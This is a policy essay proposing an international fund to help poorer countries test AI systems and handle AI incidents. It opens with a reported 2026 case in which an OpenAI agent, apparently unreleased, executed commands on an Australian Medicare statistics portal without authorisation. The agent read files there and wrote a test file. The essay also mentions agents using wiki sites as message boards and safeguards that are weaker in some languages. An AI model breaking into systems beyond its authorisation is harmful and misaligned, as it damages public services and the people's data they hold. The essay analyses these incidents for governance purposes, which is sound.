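The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website run by the agency Services Australia, with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

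Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government called the impact minor.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
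| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the national cyber agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

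The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the breach. Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia, and Services Australia took another five to close the portal. OpenAI therefore caused far more of the delay than the government did, but the government had also failed to detect the breach on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

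### Which capacities would have helped

Better network security might have prevented the breach. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was a dated system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Testing models before public use would not have prevented it, because OpenAI had not released this agent and no Australian agency had bought it.

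The month before, the government had advised its agencies to prepare for AI-assisted attacks by fixing basic weaknesses. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that they did not need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves. The advice included replacing or isolating old systems, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*.

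This is encouraging for poorer countries. The same work keeps out human hackers, and an ordinary cybersecurity project can pay for it without any special knowledge of AI.

Australia received good advice but was still slow to report a breach. In 2024 the national auditor found that Services Australia had no policy for managing security incidents, no timeline for escalating them and no defined way to investigate them, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*. The agency accepted all ten of the auditor's recommendations, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. It may have carried them all out by 2026, but it still took five days to tell the national cyber agency about the breach. Australia can afford its own experts, so an agency with fewer staff could easily take longer.

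Australia's AI Safety Institute, opened in early 2026, heard about the breach nine days after the email. The agency's security chief said he had concentrated on confirming and containing the problem. A representative of the minister then suggested informing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A country can set up a safety institute and still leave it out of an incident response unless someone has decided in advance who tells whom.

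The security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement. Secrecy is reasonable until a security flaw is fixed, but it delays the warning to other governments with similar websites.

Australia could question the company more easily than most countries could. The prime minister said his government had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Kwon travelled from the United States to appear before a parliamentary committee. A small country might get only the email. Access to senior people also has limits, because a government can't ask about an incident it doesn't know about. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, the deputy prime minister met Altman about a week before the government learned of the breach.

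No regulator could have searched for the incident for OpenAI. The company says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute started with A$30 million and an advisory role without legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The A$30 million would pay for about six weeks of OpenAI's review.

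Outsiders sometimes find incidents first. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after a news report about a German site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Australia now wants to require AI companies to report incidents. On 10 November, the government accepted every recommendation of a review into an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue and open the models for evaluation. But UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying an account in The Guardian, says the government will consider these duties. The duties also include managing serious risks, publishing safety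 frameworks and keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use.

The government plans a new regulator to enforce the rules. Another country could copy the law quickly, but its regulator would still need staff who can understand a safety framework and judge whether an evaluation was done well.

### What the United Nations offers

The UN's plans focus more on helping countries use AI. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which the Secretary-General published in July 2025, defines the minimum capacity every country should have as skills, computing power, data, AI models, a national strategy and international collaboration. Strategy and collaboration can include rules about risk, but the other four are mainly what a country needs to build or adapt AI systems.

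The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that develop leading models (tier 4). It mentions IT security among the problems that laws should address as a country moves up to tier 3. That is too late for the danger Australia faced, because even a tier 0 country has government websites, and an agent looking for statistics about the country could break into them.

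Helping governments use AI can also help them control it. An official who has never used a model will struggle to test one, and the UN expects basic capacity to help regulators write guidelines on risk. But a country doesn't need its own data centre to update an old server or monitor an inbox, so a government planning to control risks would probably buy different things first.

Several UN agencies already offer help:

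- The UN Development Programme (UNDP) assesses countries' AI landscape and readiness.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) runs the AI Skills Coalition, an open learning platform with 50 partners.
- UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a programme on AI for the public sector.

The report says that such programmes would benefit from larger and steadier funding. It also proposes a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for the money, with a target of $3 billion (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He listed the fund's purposes as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He called for AI to be safe in the same speech, but did not list safety among those purposes.

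In the UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9* marks the financing milestone as "Completed" because the Secretary-General submitted his report. A report on how to raise money does not give a regulator more staff, so this is like counting an IMF mission as a result.

### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is one of the closest equivalents to the diagnosis the IMF makes in an FSSR. Governments use it when putting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence into practice.

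UNESCO also trains officials from Africa and small island states to use the method. ITU describes a six-month programme, the AI Ethics Action Cohorts, in which officials apply the assessment to a real AI governance problem in their own country. They get help from an expert mentor and each other. They also learn to use UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which should help a ministry that is considering buying an AI system.

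UNESCO helps with the first of the four jobs, testing systems before the public uses them, and perhaps with deciding what to ask a seller. Its method is built around ethics, so it is less obviously suited to securing a server or handling a report that arrives overnight, as OpenAI's email did at 2.42 a.m.

The mentoring is a form of follow-up and may suit officials better than a list of recommendations. But it is unclear whether a country that completes UNESCO's assessment then gets a funded project, as most countries do after an FSSR. Without a project, the agency may lose much of the benefit when the trained officials change jobs.

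Existing UN funds may not fill the gap. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that they had limited expertise in AI and did not always fund recipients outside the UN system. A government that needed to hire two security analysts might therefore have to look elsewhere.

### Help from institutes, banks and other governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is made up of public bodies with more technical knowledge of dangerous AI than most ministries. Its members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). The British institute tests advanced systems, does research and shares information. In *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, Lundie (2025) expected the Australian institute to do similar work.

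This expertise suits the testing job well, but a network of institutes is most useful to a government that already has an institute. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, roughly 20 times what donors gave the FSSF each year in its first phase to help dozens of countries. Few small countries could pay for anything like it, and a country without an institute would have nobody to send to the network's meetings.

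The newer Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building serves a wider group. Centres from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean formed it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). It grew out of cooperation between Saudi Arabia and Kenya. One of the founders, a centre in Riyadh under UNESCO's patronage, works on AI ethics, according to Okaz.

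The network's stated aim is to narrow the gap in AI capacity between countries. When members discussed it in India that February, an Indian official described plans to teach AI in all university courses, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). That would help a country use AI and might supply its regulators with staff, but it would take years.

China supports the network. At its launch, a Chinese diplomat spoke of equal participation, joint development and shared benefits, according to Hunan Provincial Government's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026). China has also started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). It is unclear how much money the new organisation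 has or whether it will help members test systems and handle incidents. If it does offer such help, countries will have a second place to ask for it, which would make it easier to turn down a standard from the first.

Germany's development agency, GIZ, offers help closer to a regulator's work. Its five-module course trains policymakers in AI governance. They practise writing rules for government purchases of AI, for assessing an algorithm's effects, and for trying out new systems under supervision.

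The UN's financing report says that more than 87 percent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This is hard to interpret because officials implement a national strategy together, so several graduates may be counting the same one. Some of those governments would also have written a strategy without the course. The figure is still notable, given that 59 percent of UN members, and 84 percent of the least developed countries, had no strategy in 2024. But Australia had a national AI plan when the agent broke into its portal, so having a strategy is weak evidence of how well a government will handle an incident.

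The largest sums are for building AI industries. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. The UN warned that many such announcements lacked a stated source of funding. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might get nothing from the schemes announced so far.

Multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, already pay for some AI projects. The UN values them as partners for their experience in financing technology infrastructure, which again suggests a focus on using AI. But a loan for a new government computer system could also pay for securing it, if the borrower asks.

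### What India and Geneva added

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in the series held in a developing country. Guterres used it to ask for his fund and to welcome the planned network of centres. He also said he hoped the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due that July in Geneva, would make progress on common safety measures.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Safety and trustworthiness was one of its four themes, and participants acknowledged that AI was improving faster than methods of managing its risks, as Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports.

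The co-chairs then listed four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise weighed against its risks, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None specifically covers testing AI systems or reporting incidents.

The two co-chairs said that countries need capacity as well as access to AI, and in their summary they stressed the capacity to govern it. This is closer to what a regulator needs than Guterres's list in New Delhi was, but the summary does not oblige anyone to pay. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the meeting in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) that commitments needed financing and measurable progress. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

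### How much of the help deals with risk

| Offer | Money | Main use | From diagnosis to paid help |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO assessment and training | No figure | Governing AI ethically | Assessment and six months of mentoring; further funding unclear |
| UNDP assessments | No figure | Judging a country's readiness for AI | Assessment; further funding unclear |
| ITU AI Skills Coalition | No figure | Learning about AI | Courses without a national diagnosis |
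| German training | No figure | Writing AI strategies and rules | Course; further funding unclear |
| Network of safety institutes | Members fund their own institutes | Testing advanced AI | For cooperation between institutes |
| Global Network of Centers | No figure | Building AI capacity | Unclear |
| African AI fund | $60 billion planned | Building AI industries | Unclear |
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion sought | Building basic AI capacity | Would pay for national plans, if donors contribute |

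The share of funding that goes to controlling AI risks can't be calculated, because the offers closest to that purpose have no stated amount and the UN does not divide its proposed fund between using AI and controlling its risks. The two large sums in the table are both mainly for building and using AI, and regulators can't count on either today. The help governments can get now for controlling risks is mostly training, advice and contact with other officials.

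None of the offers clearly combines an assessment of a country's ability to control AI risks with funding to fix the weaknesses it finds. The Global Fund might do this if it raises the money and governments include security and incident reporting in their plans.

The emphasis on AI use in current assistance may reflect what governments want rather than what donors prefer. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments may instead be asking for what they expect to get, as some small states did with the IMF. Their answers may also depend on which ministry replied, since a ministry that wants to attract AI companies will have different priorities from an agency that has to keep an old statistics portal running.

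## Designing an assistance fund for AI safety standards

A fund that assessed how well a country can control AI risks, and then paid to fix the weaknesses, would fill a gap left by current programmes. Technical assistance in finance provides evidence on most of the choices the fund's designer would face. It provides less evidence on how to protect countries that are waiting for help, because bank supervisors in that position get no formal protection. Two treaties outside finance do provide it.

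### Two treaties that tie duties to help

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, richer countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which must meet "all agreed incremental costs" that developing countries face in complying. An incremental cost is what compliance adds to a country's normal spending. For example, if a refrigerator factory spends $500,000 converting its production line and the new line saves it $100,000, the incremental cost is $400,000. Donors' shares follow the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, and their contributions must be additional to other aid. The fund can't spend anything in a country without that country's agreement.

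The treaty also gave developing countries with low consumption of the chemicals ten more years to comply. According to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, their ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". If a country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because it received too little money or technology, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then. The country is still obliged to comply, but the parties' review also covers the donors' failure to provide enough support.

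The Trade Facilitation Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) aims to get goods through customs faster. It came into force in February 2017, according to the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*. Each developing country sorts the agreement's duties into three categories for itself:

| Category | When the country must comply |
|---|---|
| A | At once, or within a year for the least developed countries |
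| B | On a later date that the country chooses |
| C | On a later date, after it has received help |

For category C obligations, the country lists the help it needs, donors report what they have arranged, and the country then sets a final date for compliance. The WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement* gives a least developed country up to five and a half years to set that date. If the country later falls behind, it can extend the date by up to three years without permission, while other developing countries can extend theirs by up to 18 months. A country that still can't comply, and can't get a longer extension, can report that it lacks the capacity. Five independent experts then examine the claim, and for a time other members cannot bring a trade dispute over that obligation.

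The agreement's funding commitments are much weaker. Donors only "agree to facilitate" help on "mutually agreed terms", so no donor owes any particular sum. A country without a donor can keep waiting without facing a dispute, but its customs service stays as slow as before.

The Montreal Protocol obliges donors to pay, but they still negotiate the total. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need, and allAfrica reported that $335 million of it was left over from earlier years. The previous round had raised just under $1 billion, then a record, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

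Reluctant donors may not be the whole explanation. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained in a briefing for the fund's committee that much of the budget was unspent (EIA (2025)). Donors will hesitate to give more while the fund still holds a third of a billion dollars.

An AI fund could combine agreed contributions, as in the first treaty, with automatic extra time, as in the second. If donors then paid only half of what countries needed, those countries would at least not be in breach of their obligations.

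### Which standards should qualify

The simplest choice would be for the fund to support a single standard written by the countries that lead in AI. The FSSF came close to this in banking when it counted passing Basel II or III into law as a success. The likely failure is mock compliance, because a government can quickly pass a standard into law without putting it into practice.

At the other extreme, the fund could support any national AI plan. Governments would then probably spend much of the money on skills and data centres, which other programmes already tend to fund, and the old statistics portal would stay online.

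A better choice is to fund the jobs a standard is meant to do, such as testing systems before public use or handling incident reports, and to accept any rule that does them. For incident reports, the test might be whether a warning sent overnight gets within a day to someone who can shut down the affected system. Services Australia would have failed that test, since it took five days to close the Medicare portal after OpenAI's email. A country could pass using a foreign standard, a simplified version of one, or its own rule.

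A list of jobs risks being too vague. Every country could claim success at "better incident response", so each job needs a result that an outsider can check.

### Who should diagnose the weaknesses

The organisation that provides the help could also make the diagnosis, as in an FSSR, but its experts might then recommend their own services. Under the WTO agreement, countries decide for themselves what they can't do. That respects their judgement, but a ministry could put everything expensive in category C, and the independent experts only get involved at the end.

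The AI fund could start with the country's own sorting and then send a small team to check it. The team's employer should be ineligible for the follow-up contract. With the government's permission, the team could send a mock incident report to the agency's public inbox and time the response, which would show more than asking whether the agency has a policy. The team should also say which weakness to fix first, which FSAP assessors often failed to do.

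The team would have to test AI systems in the country's own languages. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a UN scientific panel's finding that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in one of these languages. No foreign safety institute is likely to test in all of them. The panel points to test sets developed with native speakers.

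When one team assesses a country and a separate adviser helps it, officials have to explain everything twice, as FSAP countries knew well. Paying one member of the assessment team to work alongside the incoming adviser for a month would avoid most of this repetition.

### Who should control the money

Recipients have no seats on the FSSF's committee, and at the Almaty centre some of those who had seats could not use them well.

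The Multilateral Fund has a stronger arrangement. According to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its committee, and the two groups take turns chairing it. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With everyone present and voting, that means at least ten votes, including four from each group. Under the committee's terms of reference, the fund also pays for developing countries' delegates to travel to meetings (UNEP Ozone Secretariat).

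An AI fund should copy this voting rule and also pay for a technical adviser who works only for the recipients' delegates. An official from a five-person ministry can't alone read a 200-page work plan and check a testing budget.

Equal votes do not guarantee funding, however. Donors who dislike the committee's decisions can give less next time or fund their own projects. If donors have agreed on what share each will contribute, giving less is more embarrassing, but they can still do it.

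The fund could ask countries that host AI developers to pay more than their UN share, since their companies create much of the risk. These countries may well refuse, and the fund would then have to start with voluntary contributions, as the FSSF did. Companies could contribute too, but they should not have a vote, because they would have an interest in which standards qualify.

### What the fund should pay for

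Paying only for advice would be cheap but would leave a regulator with nothing to run its tests on. The fund could instead pay for a whole agency, but that would be expensive, and the agency might close when the money stopped.

The Montreal Protocol's rules lie between these two. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes the costs of converting factories, buying patents, retraining staff and adapting technology to local conditions. The fund covers extra running costs only for a transition period, and its reviewers must account for savings and choose the most cost-effective option.

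The list also covers replacing equipment early, which would suit old government computer systems. If a ministry replaces a server four years earlier than planned, the extra cost is that of buying it four years sooner, which is less than the price of the server. The fund and the ministry would probably argue about what the ministry would otherwise have done, since the ministry gains by claiming that it had no plans to replace the server. Standard payments for common jobs would avoid many of these arguments.

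Technical assistance in banking mostly provided expertise. A fund for AI would have to add several things, most obviously access to the models. An ordinary paid account is enough to check how a chatbot answers questions in Somali. But to find out what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards, testers may need the company to switch some of them off. A small regulator is unlikely to negotiate that, but a fund acting for 20 countries might succeed. The fund's own testing team should run the riskier tests, because such access would be hard to keep secure if 20 regulators each had it.

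Testers also need computing power, since they may have to run a model thousands of times. Renting it makes more sense than building data centres that recipients can't afford to run. The UN's trade and development body has proposed a shared global facility for AI infrastructure, according to WAM's *Global AI market to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033* (2026). The facility is meant to widen access to AI, but regulators could reserve some of its computing time for testing.

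Information about incidents would be harder to get. The fund could keep a list of contacts in every country, so that a warning like OpenAI's need not go to a public inbox. It could also run a desk that takes reports from companies at any hour. The desk's staff could then warn other governments with similar systems, without naming the victim until the victim had fixed the flaw. But they could pass on only what companies disclose, and in most cases only a company's home government can force it to disclose incidents promptly.

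A shortage of AI specialists may be the biggest constraint, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. The fund could use ordinary cybersecurity staff for much of the work and reserve the AI specialists for testing models. It should also pay for some local posts during the transition, because more training would not fix the understaffing that held back many FSSF projects.

### How to deliver the help

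A resident adviser would suit incident response, which involves several agencies and a lot of persuasion. For example, the telecoms and health ministries may each insist that a warning was the other's responsibility, and someone has to be there to deal with that. A shared team could handle model testing, because the same people can test a system for several countries at once. Courses could introduce the subject to everyone else.

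If every country had an adviser for two years, the fund would need 40 years of advisers' time. With the diagnoses taking up the first year of a five-year programme, it would need about ten advisers at a time for the other four years. The FSSF appointed nine in its whole first phase. If the fund cannot find ten good people, neighbouring countries will have to share advisers, as they do at the IMF's regional centres.

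Speed matters more than it did in banking, because an attacker could exploit a known flaw at any point during a wait as long as Uzbekistan's 15 months. The AI fund should be able to advance up to, say, $100,000 of a country's funding within weeks of the diagnosis, without waiting for the full plan. Some of these advances will go on the wrong repair, but fixing dangerous flaws early would be worth the waste.

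### A budget for 20 countries

The IMF's spending on the FSSF is a starting point for estimating costs. Its accounts show $10.2 million for the part of the fund responsible for the banking diagnoses. The fund paid for 21 of the 26 diagnoses, or about $0.48 million each, though this may be too high if the $10.2 million also covered other work. A follow-up project with a resident adviser cost $1.02 million on average. Without the IMF's 7 percent fee, a diagnosis and a follow-up project total $1.41 million per country.

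All the other figures in the next two tables are assumptions chosen to show the range, not prices that a company or government has quoted.

| Cost per country | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and adviser project | 1.41 | 1.41 | FSSF prices | FSSF prices |
| Extra pay for specialists | 0.49 | 1.97 | Pay is 70% of the first row, and AI work costs 1.5 times as much as banking work | Pay is 70% of the first row, and AI work costs 3 times as much |
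| Computing and model access | 0.15 | 1.50 | $50,000 a year for three years | $500,000 a year for three years |
| Test sets in local languages | 0.10 | 0.40 | Two languages at $50,000 each | Four languages at $100,000 each |
| Local posts | 0.36 | 1.44 | Four posts at $30,000 a year for three years | Eight posts at $60,000 a year for three years |
| Independent checks | 0.10 | 0.20 | Two visits at $50,000 each | Two visits at $100,000 each |
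| Total | 2.61 | 6.92 | | |

In the low case, most advisers are cybersecurity specialists, who are easier to hire, and countries mainly test models already on sale. In the high case, the fund competes with AI companies for staff and runs large tests.

| Cost of the whole fund over five years | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 country programmes | 52.2 | 138.4 | Totals from the table above |
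| Shared testing team and incident desk | 10.0 | 40.0 | Low: 10 people at $200,000 a year. High: 20 people at $400,000 a year |
| Committee and final evaluation | 0.5 | 1.0 | More than the FSSF's $0.24 million, to pay for recipients' travel and advice |
| Management fee | 4.4 | 12.6 | 7%, as at the IMF |
| Total | 67.1 | 192.0 | |

At the FSSF's prices, assisting the same 20 countries would have cost about $30 million. The AI fund would cost two to six times as much, which works out to $13 million to $38 million a year. Donors gave the FSSF about $4 million a year in its first phase, so they would have to give the AI fund much more. But even in the high case, the fund's total cost is only about 6 percent of the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI.

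Specialist pay and the shared team account for about half the difference between the two cases. Before setting a budget, a designer should therefore find out what it costs to hire a competent tester. In the low case, the shared team of ten is barely large enough, because staffing one seat at the incident desk around the clock takes about five people.

The budget's largest omission is the cost of replacing old government computer systems. One national health portal could use up a country's whole allocation, so borrowing from a development bank is more realistic for big replacements. The budget also omits the cost of keeping local posts and computing from year four, which a country would have to cover itself at $170,000 a year in the low case and $980,000 in the high case. Finance ministers should see these figures before they sign.

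Environmental aid provides a rough check on these sums. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that the Multilateral Fund's committee approved 43 projects in 22 countries for $14 million at one meeting in Montreal. That is about $0.6 million per country, and the committee meets twice a year. A total of $2.6 million over several years would not be unusual by comparison, but $6.9 million probably would be.

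### Where banking is a poor guide

The Basel Core Principles change slowly, so an examiner trained 15 years ago still knows most of what matters. AI safety standards are unsettled, and a test designed for chatbots may miss what an agent can do. A country may therefore spend part of its money on skills and test sets that soon go out of date. The fund should hold back some of each country's budget until the second or third year and spend first on things that will be useful whichever standard is adopted, such as a working contact list.

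The fund would also need a standing technical panel to revise the list of jobs and the prices. The Montreal Protocol has one, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how it briefed governments on the money needed before they negotiated the replenishment. The WTO's timetable would be a bad model, because a very poor country can take five and a half years to choose a date for meeting a duty, which might be obsolete by then.

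A more serious difference is that few countries host a frontier developer. A bank supervisor has banks to inspect, and a country under the Montreal Protocol has its own chemicals to phase out, so each solves part of the problem by complying. Most recipients of AI assistance could only limit the damage after a foreign company makes a mistake. A perfectly run agency in Canberra might have closed the portal on the day of OpenAI's email, but it could not have made OpenAI supervise its agent better. The countries where developers are based would therefore still need their own rules, even with the fund in place.

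If a company in a donor country causes the incidents, paying for another country's defences looks more like compensation than generosity, and a threat to withdraw the money is harder to defend.

Companies also know far more about AI than regulators. About 100 firms and a small group of economies control most AI research, patents and computing power, according to WAM. The fund will need company engineers as teachers, and it may have to accept free access to models in place of cash. The Montreal Protocol allows some contributions in kind, but a company can put whatever price it likes on access that costs it almost nothing to provide, so the fund should count these contributions separately from cash. It should also exclude company staff from the diagnosis and from advising on which rule to adopt.

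Compliance might be easier to check in AI than in banking, where loan files are confidential. Anyone with access to a model can test it in a local language, and an evaluator can send another simulated incident report two years later. Mock compliance should be harder to hide when outsiders can repeat the tests.

### If a country declines

If a country refuses, the fund could leave it out, or the fund's members could penalise it. The financial record suggests a third possibility, in which the fund does nothing but the government suspects it will lose something else by refusing.

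Several kinds of pressure could accompany an offer of AI assistance. A large market might be open only to AI services from countries that follow its standard. A government that controls exports of advanced chips could approve sales more readily to countries that adopt its preferred rules, and a company could withhold its newest models from countries without a regulator it recognised. Offering a country additional chips would be an inducement, but threatening to withhold chips it would otherwise have received would be a penalty.

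Help tied to sales can work in a similar way. The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa. According to the Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026), the country's export finance office supports Emirati companies that want to sell there and can lend directly to governments that buy from them. The article mentions no safety standard as a condition, but a ministry that relied on one foreign supplier for its computing would find it awkward to reject a standard that the supplier's government favoured.

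The Montreal Protocol openly penalized countries outside the treaty by restricting trade with them. But its Article 4, printed in East Germany's official gazette (*Gesetzblatt Teil II Nr. 11*, 1989), let parties permit imports from a country that had not joined if it fully complied with the controls and submitted its data.

For a poor country, this was less generous than it sounds. To qualify, an outsider had to meet the main timetable, without the ten-year delay for developing countries and without money from the fund. An AI fund should judge countries that stay out by the timetable that applies to those that join. It could also write these terms into its founding agreement:

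- Every country gets incident warnings and basic security advice, whether or not it takes part.
- Donors promise in writing that refusal will not affect other aid, loans, chip sales or access to models.
- A country can accept help with one job and refuse the others.
- A country that gets the same result under its own rules gets the same recognition.
- A country can leave without repaying anything and can keep its equipment and test sets.

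The promise about chips and models is the most likely to fail. Security officials usually decide on chip exports, and they won't feel bound by something an aid agency signed. Companies aren't bound by a donor's promise either, unless they also sign it. The fund could publish complaints and report each year on what happened to countries that refused. If no country has refused anything after five years, the committee should find out why before it calls this a success.

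If countries can refuse the standards without penalty, some will stay poorly protected, and attackers may use their systems against others. Governments that think this justifies a penalty should argue for it openly and keep it separate from the fund. Otherwise, officials in the countries receiving help will reasonably wonder what the fund's advisers report to those governments.

### Rules the recipients did not write

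A strong objection to such a fund is that it would export rules its recipients had no part in writing. According to WAM, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are absent from the major forums on AI governance. Paying those countries to catch up with decisions made elsewhere could make their absence look acceptable.

Shared governance would give recipients some protection against unsuitable standards. On a committee like the Multilateral Fund's, four of the seven recipient members could stop the fund from supporting a standard they thought unsuitable. Donors would know this, so they would probably consult recipients earlier.

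But controlling the fund's spending would not let the committee decide what the standard says. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries are also parties to the treaty, so they have a say in the obligations as well as the spending. An AI fund without a treaty would give its recipients only a veto over subsidies. If they used it and the largest markets adopted the standard anyway, recipients might have to follow it without the help. The committee's seven members also can't speak for all 20 countries, even if the seats rotate.

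The fund could narrow this gap by paying for recipients to attend the meetings where officials and companies write standards, and for a few experts to draft amendments for them. It could also refuse to support any standard until the people writing it had answered the recipients' written comments. They might ignore the fund if they didn't need its money to spread their rules, but most would want other countries to apply a standard properly.

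The reply is therefore a stronger defence of the fund than of the standards. The fund's rules would at least let it pay an expert to help a country argue for adopting only half of a standard.
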